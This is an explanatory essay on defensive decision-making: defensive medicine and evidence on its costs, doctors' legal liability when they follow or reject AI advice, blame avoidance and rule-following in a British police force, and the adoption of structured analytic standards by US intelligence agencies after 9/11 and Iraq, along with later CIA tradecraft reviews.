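Recent surveys elsewhere have produced similar figures, which depend heavily on what doctors are asked. *Defensive medicine practices and workplace violence among physicians* found that 95 per cent of 340 doctors in Egypt reported at least one defensive practice, but the question covered their whole careers. *Defensive medicine practices and attitudes toward malpractice among physicians in Jordan* found that 84 per cent of 211 doctors reported doing something defensive at least sometimes. However, only about a fifth usually or always ordered unnecessary tests, and 65 per cent had never performed an unnecessary invasive procedure.

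Estimates of the cost vary even more. Harvard School of Public Health's *Medical liability costs in U.S. pegged at 2.4 percent* (2010) reports that Mello and colleagues put the cost of the American medical liability system at $55.6 billion in 2008, or 2.4 per cent of health spending. Defensive medicine made up $45.6 billion of that, or about 2 per cent of health spending. *Defensive medicine through the lens of the managerial perspective* divides this into $38.8 billion for hospitals and $6.8 billion for physicians. Mello and colleagues warned, in a passage that McKnight's quotes, that the defensive-medicine figures in particular rested on "substantial assumptions and extrapolations".

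Other writers have been less careful. The clinical review *Defensive Medicine* gives a range of $46 billion to $300 billion. It also attributes to Mello and colleagues a figure of $55 billion for defensive medicine, which is close to their total for the whole liability system. Artinger and colleagues repeat an estimate from a 2009 paper by the company Jackson Healthcare of 30 per cent of all American health spending, about fifteen times the share Mello and colleagues estimated.

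### When patients cannot sue

A better way to measure defensive medicine is to compare patients who can sue with similar patients who cannot. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in an article also called *Defensive Medicine*, made this comparison in the US Military Health System. Active-duty soldiers cannot sue over negligent care at a military hospital, but they can sue over care at a civilian one. Their dependents can sue in either case.

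Frakes and Gruber compared soldiers treated on base, who could not sue, with soldiers treated off base, who could. To separate the effect of liability from other differences between military and civilian hospitals, they estimated those differences using patients who could sue in both places, and subtracted them. They also studied bases whose hospitals had closed, which pushed soldiers into civilian care where they could sue. Both methods gave about the same result. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports that, in records covering nearly 12 million people, inpatient care cost about 5 per cent less when patients could not sue, and doctors ordered 22 per cent less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber found no sign that these patients fared worse.

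Frakes and Gruber's study of military doctors is the best evidence available on how much fear of lawsuits affects care, though they call it "suggestive". Military doctors are more likely to be on a salary, so they may have less to gain from ordering tests, and soldiers are healthier than most patients. The result is also an average across many kinds of care. MIT News' *Moving beyond "defensive medicine"* reports that when Gruber and Frakes looked at about a million births in military families, they found about 4 per cent more caesarean sections where doctors were immune from lawsuits. Fear of being sued for operating seems to have made obstetricians slightly less willing to operate. Since doctors effectively earn more from caesareans, Gruber thinks this fear may sometimes correct a bias towards doing too many.

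In *How do Physicians Respond to Malpractice Allegations?*, Carroll, Cutler and Jena (2021) used data on every emergency doctor in Florida to compare doctors accused of malpractice with similar colleagues. After an allegation, the accused doctors saw 9 per cent fewer patients than those colleagues and spent 5 per cent more on each. They spent more on all kinds of patients, not only those like the one who complained, and the increase was about as large when the complaint came to nothing as when it led to a payment. This suggests that they were not just correcting a mistake the accusation had revealed. The extra care was not limited to services that other researchers rate as high-value. Carroll and colleagues estimate that allegations raise total emergency spending by only about 1 per cent, because other doctors saw the patients whom accused doctors no longer treated.

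Fang, Li and Xiang (2025), in *Fear and Defensive Medicine*, found similar behaviour in a Chinese city. After a lawsuit, doctors turned away high-risk patients, operated less and ordered more tests, but patients' outcomes did not improve. The effect faded within ten weeks. Doctors reacted about equally whether their hospital won or lost, and much more strongly when someone violently assaulted a colleague. Fang and colleagues conclude that fear mattered more than money.

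These findings help explain why studies of American malpractice reforms have given mixed results. Many states have capped the damages that juries can award, and researchers' estimates of how much caps cut spending range from nothing to 9 per cent. But insurers usually pay the damages. Doctors who are sued mostly lose time, reputation and sleep, and a cap does little to prevent those losses unless it also reduces the number of claims.

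### Why the surveys give bigger numbers

Surveys mostly count doctors who have ever done something defensive, while behavioural studies measure how much patients' care changes. If 93 doctors in 100 each ordered one needless scan for every fifty patients, a survey would correctly show that 93 per cent practised defensive medicine, but fewer than 2 per cent of patients would have had a needless scan.

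Spending totals also combine defensive behaviours whose effects can partly cancel out. Ordering extra scans and refusing risky patients both count as defensive in a survey of surgeons, but extra scans raise spending, while refusing patients may lower it.

The Pennsylvania doctors also had a reason to give high figures, because they answered the survey during a crisis in the state's malpractice insurance market. Those who worried most about their insurance reported the most defensive practice. Doctors may also misjudge their own motives, since an extra scan can reassure the doctor as well as protect her from a lawsuit.

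The behavioural studies probably miss some defensive behaviour too. Frakes and Gruber measured only the effect of lawsuits, but a military doctor whose patient cannot sue still has a reputation to protect, and she may have learned her habits while treating patients who could sue. Their estimate that defensive medicine accounts for 5 per cent of inpatient spending is more trustworthy than any survey's estimate of its cost, but surveys are the only direct evidence of how many doctors have ever practised it.

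Some defensive practice may also protect doctors from claims. The clinical review cites a study of hospital doctors in which those who spent the most per stay faced claims at a rate of 0.3 per cent a year, compared with 1.5 per cent for those who spent the least. The high spenders may have differed in other ways, but ordering a scan would be an understandable response to these figures.

### Following the AI

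Doctors now also have to decide what to do with advice from AI. More than 80 per cent of American physicians use AI professionally, up from 38 per cent in 2023, according to an American Medical Association survey reported in *AMA Survey* (Pennic, 2026). According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one.

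Evidence on whether fear of liability changes how doctors treat AI advice comes mostly from interviews and hypothetical cases. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, three of 20 British health professionals worried about the legal consequences of not following an AI tool, while two liked that it would document the reasons for their decisions. Mansi and Riedl (2025) interviewed ten doctors for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, and some worried that they or their colleagues would default to the AI's answer in a busy hospital.

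Experiments with hypothetical lawsuits suggest which choice is easier to defend. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), American adults imagined themselves as jurors in a case where a cancer patient was harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on her chemotherapy dose. They rated the reasonableness of the doctor's decision on a seven-point scale. A doctor who gave an unusual dose scored 5.16 when following the AI's advice and 4.74 when going against it. German physicians also judged the doctor more favorably when the AI had recommended the unusual dose, but members of the German public did not. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, the Americans rated following and rejecting its advice about equally, so a doctor risked little by following it.

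A written workflow can protect a doctor even when it makes no difference to the patient. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. Nearly 75 per cent of jurors found that he had failed in his duty of care when he had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53 per cent when he had also looked at it beforehand, though he missed the bleed in both cases. The experiment did not test whether reading scans twice catches more bleeds, but a hospital's lawyers might recommend it even if it doesn't.

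In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu tested whether responsibility affects diagnosis. They gave 96 Chinese doctors ten cases each, with advice from an AI, and varied what they told the doctors about who was responsible. Doctors who bore full responsibility got 59.6 per cent of the diagnoses right, against 59.2 per cent for doctors given no such instructions. Doctors who shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers got 49.6 per cent right, and those the system reminded of their responsibility when they disagreed with the AI got 71.7 per cent. The results are uncertain because each group had only 24 doctors and there were no real patients or lawsuits, but the study found no evidence that making doctors bear all the blame makes them more careful.

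Richard Anderson, who runs the largest physician-owned malpractice insurer in the United States, reports in KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026) that he has so far seen almost no lawsuits involving AI. He still advises doctors to document each time they reject an AI's recommendation. His company has an interest in well-documented files, and the advice is probably sound for a doctor who ends up in court. But if doctors have to write a note only when they disagree with the AI, agreeing becomes quicker as well as safer. *Augmentation or erosion?* recommends that doctors record their reasons whether they accept or reject the advice, which would at least make the paperwork equal.

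## Why do public officials replace judgment with rules?

Public officials replace judgment with rules partly because they can cite a rule in their defence when things go wrong. Self-protection is seldom the only reason, since rules can also make services more consistent and sometimes more accurate. Doctors and managers who decide defensively pick a safe option in a single case, while an organisation that writes a rule makes that choice for everyone in advance.

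### Losses, gains and the surrender of discretion

The theory began with elections. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones. He attributed this to voters' "negativity bias", their tendency to react more strongly to real or potential losses than to gains. A politician who takes £100 from one group and gives it to another of the same size therefore loses more support than they gain. Weaver listed several responses, including keeping awkward issues off the agenda, finding scapegoats and passing decisions to someone else. He added that politicians will even give up discretion, the freedom to choose between courses of action, when using it could have brought them credit.

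Members of the US Congress replaced judgment with a rule for their own salaries. *Discretion and Blame Avoidance* (Hood, 2020) describes a procedure that Representative Vic Fazio adopted in the 1980s, under which a pay rise took effect automatically unless the House voted it down. Members could wait until the deadline for stopping the rise had passed, then vote against it to please their constituents.

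In a hypothetical example, a minister can let caseworkers use their judgment, which gets 90 cases in 100 right, or impose a fixed rule that gets 85 right. If they use judgment, she earns one point of credit for each success and loses *L* points for each failure. Under the rule, she earns no credit because the results look automatic, but she loses only 0.2*L* points for each failure because she can show that her staff followed instructions. Over 100 cases, she scores 90 − 10*L* with judgment and −3*L* with the rule, so the rule is better for her when *L* is greater than about 12.9.

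Suppose an official's own judgment produces 10 wrong decisions in every 100 and a rule produces 15, but the rule removes 80% of the blame she gets for failures and all of the credit she gets for successes. Her score is credit minus blame. If a failure brings five times as much blame as a success brings credit, judgment scores 40 and the rule −15. If it brings fifteen times as much, judgment scores −60 and the rule −45, so she writes the rule, and five more people in every hundred get the wrong decision. She starts to prefer the rule when the ratio is just under 13. If the rule removed only a third of the blame or less, she would never choose it, however angry voters were, because its 15 failures would bring her at least as much blame as the 10 under judgment.

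Some evidence suggests that negativity bias affects how politicians treat officials. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants — but not so keen on praise* reports Nielsen and Moynihan's finding that elected politicians who saw performance data held public managers more responsible for the results only when the results were poor.

Its effect on elections is less clear. Voters punish governments for welfare cuts, but they reward them about as much for expansions. Hood notes that British governments that raised taxes and cut spending did not always lose the next election. In the month before the 1931 election, an emergency coalition began cutting public sector pay and reducing unemployment benefits by a tenth, and it won the biggest landslide of the century. Politicians may therefore expect more blame than they would get, but they act on what they expect.

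### Three ways to avoid blame

Hood's *The Blame Game* extended Weaver's argument from politicians to bureaucrats and their organisations. Blame depends on people seeing a harm and holding someone responsible for it. Hood sorts the ways of avoiding blame into three families, which Boerbaitz summarises in a review of the book. Presentational strategies include spinning events favourably or keeping quiet until attention moves on. Agency strategies change who is formally responsible, for example by handing a decision to a regulator, a contractor or an expert committee. Policy and operational strategies change what an organisation does and how.

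Protocolization belongs to the policy and operational family, as does herding, in which officials decide together so that nobody can single one of them out. The two often go together. After a 1997 law required English police to keep a register of convicted sex offenders living in their area, any police force could expect blame if someone on its register reoffended. The police began to assess offenders jointly with probation officers and housing officials, agreeing and recording a risk category for each one. They also adopted formal checklists. If an offender reoffended, the agencies would find it harder to accuse each other of withholding information.

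### How a rule becomes a shield

A domestic violence policy shows how protocolization works. For her Oxford doctoral thesis, *Processes of risk and blame in a police organisation*, Farrow (2024) studied a British force she calls Stonecastle Police. Reviewers had often criticised police forces for failing to step in when partners were violent, so Stonecastle had good reason to expect blame. Its policy states that "the arrest of the perpetrator MUST be considered". Officers must write a detailed rationale for their decision, whether or not they make an arrest, and visit at least three houses on each side of the address.

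An officer can still decide against an arrest, but she then has to defend that choice in writing. If the man later kills his partner, an investigator could easily check whether she knocked on six doors, but would find it hard to establish whether she judged the danger well with what she knew that night. Farrow argues that such procedures leave the officer to prove that she acted within the guidelines, while the force does not have to prove that the guidelines were any good.

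Farrow borrows a distinction from the political scientists Hinterleitner and Sager between anticipatory blame avoidance, which people do before a failure, and reactive blame avoidance, which they do in public afterwards. Documented procedure is anticipatory, because a police force that writes its policy after a murder cannot claim that its officers were following it at the time. Once the public is angry, officials can offer only excuses, apologies, promises of an inquiry and the records they already have. Because nobody knows beforehand which cases will end badly, officials document many that do not.

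The British government's guidance for its communications staff can be read in a similar way. It defines proper conduct for press officers, which also limits how far anyone can blame an individual who followed it.

### Seven hundred hours with one police force

Farrow spent about 700 hours observing Stonecastle's staff between January 2021 and November 2022. She sat in on training and watched emergency call handlers, response officers, detectives, custody staff and a rape investigation team. She found that fear of blame started early. An officer from the department that investigates misconduct told recruits to "basically just cover your arse". A representative of the Police Federation, the officers' staff association, told them that a misconduct hearing would end in either acquittal or dismissal, leaving out lesser penalties such as a final written warning.

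Many experienced officers filed public protection notices, which pass on concerns about vulnerable people, even when they saw no need. One response officer, whom Farrow calls Nick, dealt with a man who complained that a woman was harassing him but had never asked her to stop. Nick thought a notice was disproportionate, but he filed one to show that he had acted if anyone investigated him later. The woman ended up with a domestic violence incident on her record. Safeguarding staff and response officers both complained about the large number of needless notices, but response officers kept filing them.

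Officers also consulted each other by radio before acting, which Farrow classes as herding. One officer asked her sergeant whether a man was breaking his bail conditions by visiting a pub, and the sergeant did not know either. Farrow may be reading too much into this, since asking a colleague is also the obvious way to find something out.

Her evidence comes from one force, whose own contacts chose the teams she observed. Several teams told her that the force had picked them because they were the best. But officers told her openly about their self-protective motives, and Nick had little to gain by admitting to a pointless form.

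### Does following the procedure reduce blame?

Following procedure gave Stonecastle's officers limited protection. Farrow notes that even officers who had followed every rule faced a misconduct investigation after a bad outcome, and that they experienced the investigation itself as a punishment. A superintendent described officers who found someone in distress in a parked car at five in the morning and took them to a crisis centre. The person died by suicide three hours later. The force had to refer the case to the national police watchdog because the person had recently been in contact with police. The superintendent expected that those officers would drive past next time. Farrow concludes that protocolization mainly protects the organisation, though following the rules may soften the consequences for the individual.

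Experiments offer only indirect evidence about the public. In the mock trial of the radiologist described earlier, an extra look at the scan that made no difference to the patient cut the number of jurors who found against him by a little under a third. That reduction would not quite be enough to make the minister in the example choose the rule, but her numbers are invented, and jurors judging a doctor may not think like voters judging a government.

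In survey experiments, political leaders who accept responsibility after a crisis keep more public support than those who push it onto others. However, these experiments test what leaders say afterwards, and an official who truthfully says that she followed the procedure is neither accepting blame nor passing it on. Hood's evidence that blame-avoiding arrangements work is circumstantial, as he acknowledged in 2020 when he called for systematic tests.

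Hood also describes cases in which following the rules brought blame. After the terrorist attack on London Bridge in June 2017, parking wardens reportedly fined drivers who had been forced to leave their cars there. The fines were legal, but people were outraged. George Entwistle resigned as head of the BBC in 2012 after 54 days, partly because critics thought he had interpreted his official role too narrowly. He had not read emails from colleagues and had disregarded gossip about child abuse by Jimmy Savile, one of the BBC's stars. In cases like these, people treat following the routine as a choice and blame officials for making it. Hood suspects this is most likely in a crisis, which is also when officials most need protection from blame.

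An independent check can also become less useful as a defence against blame. From 1997, the British government asked the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, to check whether the assumptions behind the Treasury's economic forecasts were reasonable. Economists disagreed so widely that the auditors could hardly call any assumption unreasonable, but ministers could say that someone independent had audited their forecasts. That defence lost much of its value after the financial crash of 2008, which hardly any forecasters had predicted.

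### When protective rules serve the public

Hood does not think blame avoidance is always bad. Blame can help establish who is responsible, and according to Boerbaitz, Hood thinks people can sometimes protect themselves and improve their organisation at the same time. Kenneth Clarke, Britain's finance minister from 1993 to 1997, is a good example. He wrote in his memoirs that controlling interest rates had left him "dangerously politically exposed". He began publishing the minutes of his monthly meetings with the governor of the Bank of England. This spread the blame, because the governor could no longer disown his advice, but it also let the public see who had advised what.

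Rules can also make decisions fairer and more accurate. National guidance from the College of Policing, the professional standards body for officers, warns that unaided judgments of risk are open to personal bias and are the least accurate kind. It recommends that officers make the decision themselves with the help of a structured list of risk factors. If the guidance is right, the invented minister's dilemma often doesn't arise, because the rule that protects her also leads to more correct decisions.

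Self-protection and good work can be hard to tell apart, even in the handling of a single phone call. A Stonecastle call handler whom Farrow calls Ruby took a call from a man who wanted his ten-year-old son arrested for breaking a television. She heard a woman in the background wondering what it takes before a parent snaps. Her deputy supervisor did not hear any threat and told her not to worry. Ruby had the recording made clearer, took it to a more senior supervisor and wrote down each step. She told Farrow that without the log she could not prove she had raised the problem. Officers who went to the house decided the danger was real and removed the boy. Farrow treats Ruby's behaviour as blame avoidance, but someone who thought only of the child might have done almost the same, though perhaps kept a shorter log.

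Boerbaitz makes this a general objection to Hood. To show that officials are avoiding blame, a researcher must either uncover their real motives, which is hard, or infer them from what happened, which is speculative. A director who delegates decisions to specialists may want better decisions, someone else to blame, or both. Leong and Howlett (2017) similarly warn in *On credit and blame* that analysts often cite blame and credit as motives without understanding them well.

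One way to test whether officials write rules mainly to protect themselves is to compare areas of government that face different amounts of blame. If they do, rules should be more common where blame is likely, whether or not harm is likely too. In domestic violence cases, blame and harm go together, so a strict policy there is weak evidence of officials' motives.

Stonecastle's handling of missing people is more revealing, because the police did the paperwork even for people they thought were probably safe. A member of staff showed Farrow an assessment of about four pages explaining why the police were treating one missing person as low risk. Staff spent about as long justifying not acting as they would have spent assigning officers. The staff member said they had to do it in case something went wrong.

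## Why did intelligence agencies adopt structured techniques after 9/11 and Iraq?

American intelligence agencies widely adopted structured techniques because Congress and the White House demanded visible reform after the failures over 9/11 and Iraq, and because many senior managers of analysis already wanted the change. Failures in intelligence, as in domestic violence policing, bring both harm and blame, so the timing of the reform doesn't show how much agencies wanted to improve and how much they wanted to protect themselves. But several people who led the reform or advised analysts wrote down their reasons, and some openly said that the agencies needed to look different.

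### Two failures in opposite directions

Structured techniques predate the intelligence failures over 9/11 and Iraq. Heuer had finished his articles for CIA analysts by 1986. In the early 1990s Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's analytic directorate, promoted linchpin analysis, in which analysts state the assumptions their argument depends on. The directorate codified its methods for considering alternatives in 1999 and 2000, according to *Tensions in Analyst-Policymaker Relations* (Davis, 2003), a paper for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center.

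Analysts could mostly choose whether to use these methods. Cardillo (2010), then head of analysis at the Defense Intelligence Agency, wrote that analysts learned their skills on the job from mentors, rather like members of a guild. At worst, he said, with admitted exaggeration, they thought they had better information than anyone else and saw no need to explain themselves.

The agencies failed to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001, and after the invasion of Iraq in 2003 nobody found the weapons of mass destruction that the agencies had described. Cardillo concluded from the 9/11 Commission that agencies did not share information, and from the commission on Iraq's weapons that their analytic process was poor. In his view Iraq shook analysts more, because the blame for 9/11 was widely shared, while the national intelligence estimate on Iraq, a formal joint judgment by the agencies, was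 their own work and was "fundamentally wrong".

Critics attacked the agencies after 9/11 for drawing too few connections between pieces of evidence, and after Iraq for drawing too many. Tetlock and Mellers call this "accountability ping-pong". They argue that agencies respond by changing how readily they issue warnings, without getting better at judging which threats are real.

Suppose analysts score the evidence that a foreign government is hiding a weapons programme. Suppose also that scores for governments without a programme follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that scores for governments with one follow the same curve shifted to an average of 1. The curves overlap a good deal, and a score of 0.5 is equally likely under either. If analysts raise the alarm whenever a score exceeds a threshold *t*, they catch a share Φ(1 −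 *t*) of the real programmes and wrongly accuse a share Φ(−*t*) of the harmless governments, where Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

| Threshold | Real programmes caught | Harmless governments accused | Errors among 100 governments of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 50% | 16 missed, 50 false alarms |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 31 missed, 31 false alarms |
| 1 | 50% | 16% | 50 missed, 16 false alarms |

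An agency with a threshold of 1 misses half of the real programmes. After a disaster it lowers the threshold to 0, and its director can truthfully tell the legislature that it now misses only a third as many, but false alarms have tripled. When a false alarm leads to a serious mistake, other critics push the threshold back up. The agency makes 66 errors at either threshold, and its analysts read the evidence as well as they did before.

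If better sources or methods raised the average score for real programmes from 1 to 2, a threshold of 1 would catch 84 per cent of them, with a false alarm rate of only 16 per cent. This would address both sets of critics' complaints, even if they still disagreed about which error is worse.

The threshold that critics demand also depends on how rare the threat is. If only 10 governments in 100 have a programme, a threshold of 0 produces about 8 correct alarms and 45 false ones. Raising it to 1 produces 5 correct alarms and 14 false ones. Even a skilled agency that watches for rare dangers will usually be wrong when it warns, so its critics will have many false alarms to cite.

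Tetlock and Mellers drew similar curves but stressed that they were speculative, since nobody knows how well real agencies distinguish danger from safety. The model also leaves out part of the history. Moving a threshold does not make agencies share what they know, and the Iraq analysts erred partly because they had stopped questioning some of their assumptions.

Still, the model helps explain why procedure appealed to agencies that had just been blamed for both kinds of error. No threshold would have satisfied all their critics, but an analyst who can show that she followed a sound method has a defense whichever kind of error she makes. Tetlock and Mellers also expect a less healthy response, in which agencies under this sort of attack may obscure their track records because fewer clear forecasts give critics less to attack.

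### The 2004 Act and Directive 203

Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in December 2004, creating a Director of National Intelligence to oversee the agencies. The Act required the new office to make someone responsible for ensuring that reports were timely, objective, independent of political considerations, based on all available sources and consistent with proper tradecraft (working methods). The office also had to evaluate the agencies' analysis against such standards and report to Congress every year. The commission on Iraq's weapons reported in 2005, and President Bush endorsed many of its recommendations.

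Thomas Fingar became the first deputy director for analysis in the new office. Two decades later, in *From Mandate to Results*, Fingar (2024) wrote that "doing something dramatic was unavoidable". He thought the Act rested partly on a story that bad intelligence had caused bad policy, and that attacking analysts was a convenient way to redirect unhappiness with the administration's decisions. If he is right, the reform began with politicians shifting blame onto an agency, one of the strategies Hood describes. But Fingar had spent his career on the side being blamed, and he also accepted that some of the criticism was deserved.

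Directive 203 turned the mandate into written standards in 2007. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence lists five broad requirements in its summary of the current version, revised in January 2015. Four repeat the Act's language about objectivity, independence, timeliness and sources. The fifth requires analysts to "implement and exhibit" nine tradecraft standards. Four of these cover sources, assumptions, alternatives and accuracy. The others require reports to express uncertainty properly, be relevant to their readers, present clear arguments, explain any change from earlier judgments and use visual material where it helps. The standard on visual material was added after 2007.

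None of the nine standards names a technique, and the agencies could have met the demand for alternatives with a well-written paragraph. But the word "exhibit" favours methods that produce a visible record, and a completed ACH matrix quickly shows a reviewer that the analyst considered more than one hypothesis. A companion directive, number 206, set rules for citing sources. Cardillo welcomed both directives because they required analysts to "show their work", which he thought made them more rigorous and made them and their managers accountable for results.

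ODNI's staff evaluate hundreds of reports from all the agencies against the standards, and each agency has to run its own reviews. Cardillo's agency had a Product Evaluation Board, which graded reports and returned comments to the people who wrote them. By 2010 he reported steady improvement against most of the standards. Reviewers can grade a report on eight of the nine standards the day it appears, but they have to wait for events to judge its accuracy. The rise in grades shows that analysts had learned to write reports in the required way, but it doesn't show whether they were right more often.

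Compliance also took time away from analysis. Analysts complained that reports took too long to get through review, and Cardillo conceded that there was some truth in this. Managers interpreted the standards differently. Analysts spent considerable time on the mechanics of sourcing and tagging documents, which he called an unintended consequence. Others worried that so much emphasis on evidence would discourage analysts from committing to a judgment. Cardillo said his own experience suggested otherwise, but he offered no figures.

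### What the insiders said they wanted

Some of the stated reasons were about improving analysts' thinking. Heuer designed ACH to keep analysts from settling on the answer they already suspected. Before the Act passed, Fingar and other senior managers had begun meeting informally to discuss problems that had long frustrated them, and they treated the law as permission to address those problems. Fingar says most of the required tradecraft repackaged what good analysts already did. The reform therefore looks more like an attempt to make existing good methods universal and visible than a response to bad ones.

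In their textbook, Heuer and Pherson recommend structured techniques partly because each one leaves a trail that other analysts and managers can follow back to the basis of a judgment. Fingar had a similar aim across agencies, whose staff often disparaged one another's work and had no common training that would have justified trusting it. He set up a joint course for new analysts so that they would work to the same standards and know each other. Smaller agencies generally welcomed it, but resistance in one of the largest was almost insurmountable.

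A third group of reasons concerns reputation, about which Fingar is unusually open. He recalls a strong consensus among managers that "we needed to make and be seen to have made significant changes". To show that the agencies had understood the criticism, he chose an outsider, the Georgetown diplomatic historian Nancy Bernkopf Tucker, to run the office that set and enforced the standards. He expected Congress to judge the new organisation largely by its national intelligence estimates, so he and a colleague decided to build the required standards into those estimates and highlight them.

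His office combined the evaluations of all the agencies into a single report for Congress so that nobody could use it to rank them. It told each agency its own strengths and weaknesses privately and offered help, which several agencies, including the Defense Intelligence Agency and the FBI, eagerly accepted. This arrangement was probably the most likely to get agencies to use their evaluations to improve rather than to attack one another, though it could also be seen as hiding their failures.

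Finally, some reasons are openly defensive. Heuer, for example, advises analysts to use ACH when they want an audit trail. Davis made the fullest defensive argument in January 2003, two months before the invasion of Iraq, when the press was reporting a dispute between the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies about Iraq's ties to al-Qaeda. Policymakers were complaining about the quality of the analysis, and analysts could not easily tell honest criticism from political pressure. Davis advised them to tighten their tradecraft to take complaints about quality "off the table". If the method was sound and the criticism continued, its political content would be easier to see.

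This self-protection differs from the defensive decisions that doctors and managers admit to. Davis wanted analysts to have the protection they needed to say something unwelcome, not to retreat to a safer conclusion. If the extra work supported their original judgment, he wrote, they were "professionally bound to stand by" it.

Davis also saw a danger that taking critics' questions so seriously would lend unwarranted support to their biases. His own paper contains an example, a nine-step method for testing a judgment that "Country X" probably has no robust nuclear weapons programme. The analysts list a few things that such a programme would need, then estimate the chance that the agencies would have missed all of them if the programme existed. In a parenthesis, Davis equates this figure with the likelihood that the programme exists.

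The two probabilities can differ widely. Suppose the team starts by giving the programme a 10 per cent chance of existing, and thinks the agencies would have a 50 per cent chance of missing every trace of it if it were real. If there is no programme, they will certainly find nothing. If the agencies find nothing, the team should then put the chance of a programme at 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.90), or about 5 per cent. A team following Davis's parenthesis would put it at 50 per cent. The later steps ask the team to reconsider its judgment as a whole, so it could still correct the mistake. But a team that took the step literally could move a long way towards its critics' view and have an orderly worksheet to defend the move.

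Fingar and Cardillo were both writing in the CIA's own journal about reforms they had helped to lead, so their claims that analysis improved need independent support, though their admissions are easier to believe. Fingar acknowledges that his account of winning analysts over might read as a "shameless ploy" but denies that it was one. His final evidence of success is that President Bush told him he had restored the president's confidence in the agencies' analysis. Restoring that confidence was part of the job Fingar had accepted, but a president can regain confidence in analysis that is no more accurate than before.

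### The 2016 assessment on trial

Analysts can cite the standards in Directive 203 to defend their work, and critics can use the same standards to find faults in it. In May 2025 CIA director John Ratcliffe asked the agency's analysts to review an assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election, which American agencies had completed on 30 December 2016. The reviewers concentrated on its most disputed judgment, that President Putin "aspired" to help Donald Trump win.

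CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) describes a rushed process in which the main authors had less than a week to write the draft and less than two days to coordinate it with other agencies. Most reviewers did not see the most sensitive evidence until a single meeting or just before it. One working day before that meeting, John Brennan, then the CIA's director, told his staff that the agency heads already agreed on what Russia had done and why.

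The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" in the disputed judgment, although it relied heavily on one classified report. A senior officer said "five people read it five ways" about a key clause in that report. The National Security Agency had only "moderate confidence", which the reviewers thought fitted Directive 203 better. The assessment also left out credible reports that Putin was more ambivalent about who won, and it considered no alternative explanation. The agency heads then insisted on attaching a summary of the Steele dossier, a set of unsubstantiated allegations, over the strong objections of its authors and several senior CIA managers.

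The same reviewers praised much of the assessment, which drew on 173 intelligence reports and 74 public sources, set out gaps in the evidence clearly and was more rigorous than most of the agencies' assessments. They checked the ambiguous clause against the raw intelligence and found that the assessment's reading was the most plausible one. They called the assessment as a whole defensible.

Each side cited the part of the review that suited it. Ratcliffe said in the agency's press statement (CIA, 2025) that the agency heads of the time had "created a politically charged environment" and set off an abnormal process. He also wrote on social media that Trump had trusted him to help end the "weaponization" of American intelligence (The Washington Times, 2025). Brian O'Neill, a retired CIA executive, replied in The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* that Ratcliffe had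 called the review proof of manipulation, though the reviewers had not said that. CNN, in a story carried by KEYT, also noted that the memo did not directly contradict any earlier intelligence. The text of the review gives Ratcliffe a good case that the process was poor and that its leaders interfered too much. The reviewers raised the possibility of a political motive behind the White House's timetable but did not establish one.

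Ordinary emails did more than any other records to damage some officials' reputations and protect others'. On 29 December 2016 the CIA's head of analysis warned Brennan that including the dossier in any form put "the credibility of the entire paper" at risk. The next day the two leaders of the CIA centre responsible for Russia advised him to drop the disputed judgment, partly because it would "open up a line of very politicized inquiry". Brennan wrote that he believed the dossier belonged in the report. More than eight years later the reviewers quoted all three emails, which reflected well on the people who had objected and badly on Brennan. The reviewers also observed that a slower and wider review would have been better tradecraft and might have deflected questions about the White House's motives, so the CIA itself counts protection from criticism among the benefits of good procedure.

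The dispute has since had legal consequences. A July 2026 article in Lawfare links it to a criminal referral of Brennan and an FBI interview with him over the same analysis. By September, according to ABC News' *Ex-CIA Director John Brennan issued subpoena in Trump "grand conspiracy" investigation* (2026), he was a target of an investigation into whether he had lied to Congress in 2023, and prosecutors had summoned him before a Florida grand jury in a wider inquiry. He denies lying, and prosecutors had not charged him. Brennan had gone to court to make the government preserve its records of the investigations, because he would need them to argue that any prosecution was vindictive.

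### Nineteen withdrawn reports

On 20 February 2026 Ratcliffe ordered the CIA to retract or substantially revise 19 reports from the previous decade. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel from outside the agencies, had identified them after reviewing hundreds, and an internal review led by the CIA's deputy director agreed with its findings. According to CIA (2026), the reports fell short of tradecraft standards and were not independent of political consideration. The agency published redacted versions of three, which deal with women's role in recruiting white violent extremists, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and contraceptive shortages during the pandemic.

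Ratcliffe said that there was "absolutely no room for bias" in the CIA's work. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, supported him. CNN's *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards* (2026) quotes Cotton as saying that he had sent such reports back for years because they contained "no intelligence". His complaint is mainly that the subjects were not worth the agency's time. Directive 203 does require analysts to be relevant to their readers, but an irrelevant report is not necessarily biased.

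Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to who had made the judgment. He said in his office's *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (2026) that tradecraft mattered, but that intelligence professionals should decide whether analysts had met its standards. He described the board's members as political appointees. O'Neill read the three published reports and found clear judgments, cited evidence and no policy recommendations. Other former officials told reporters that the choice of subjects reflected the priorities of the governments in office at the time. One report dates from the Obama administration, one from Trump's first term and one from the Biden administration. That spread is evidence against the idea that analysts were serving whichever party held power, although analysts with steady biases of their own could also have produced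 it.

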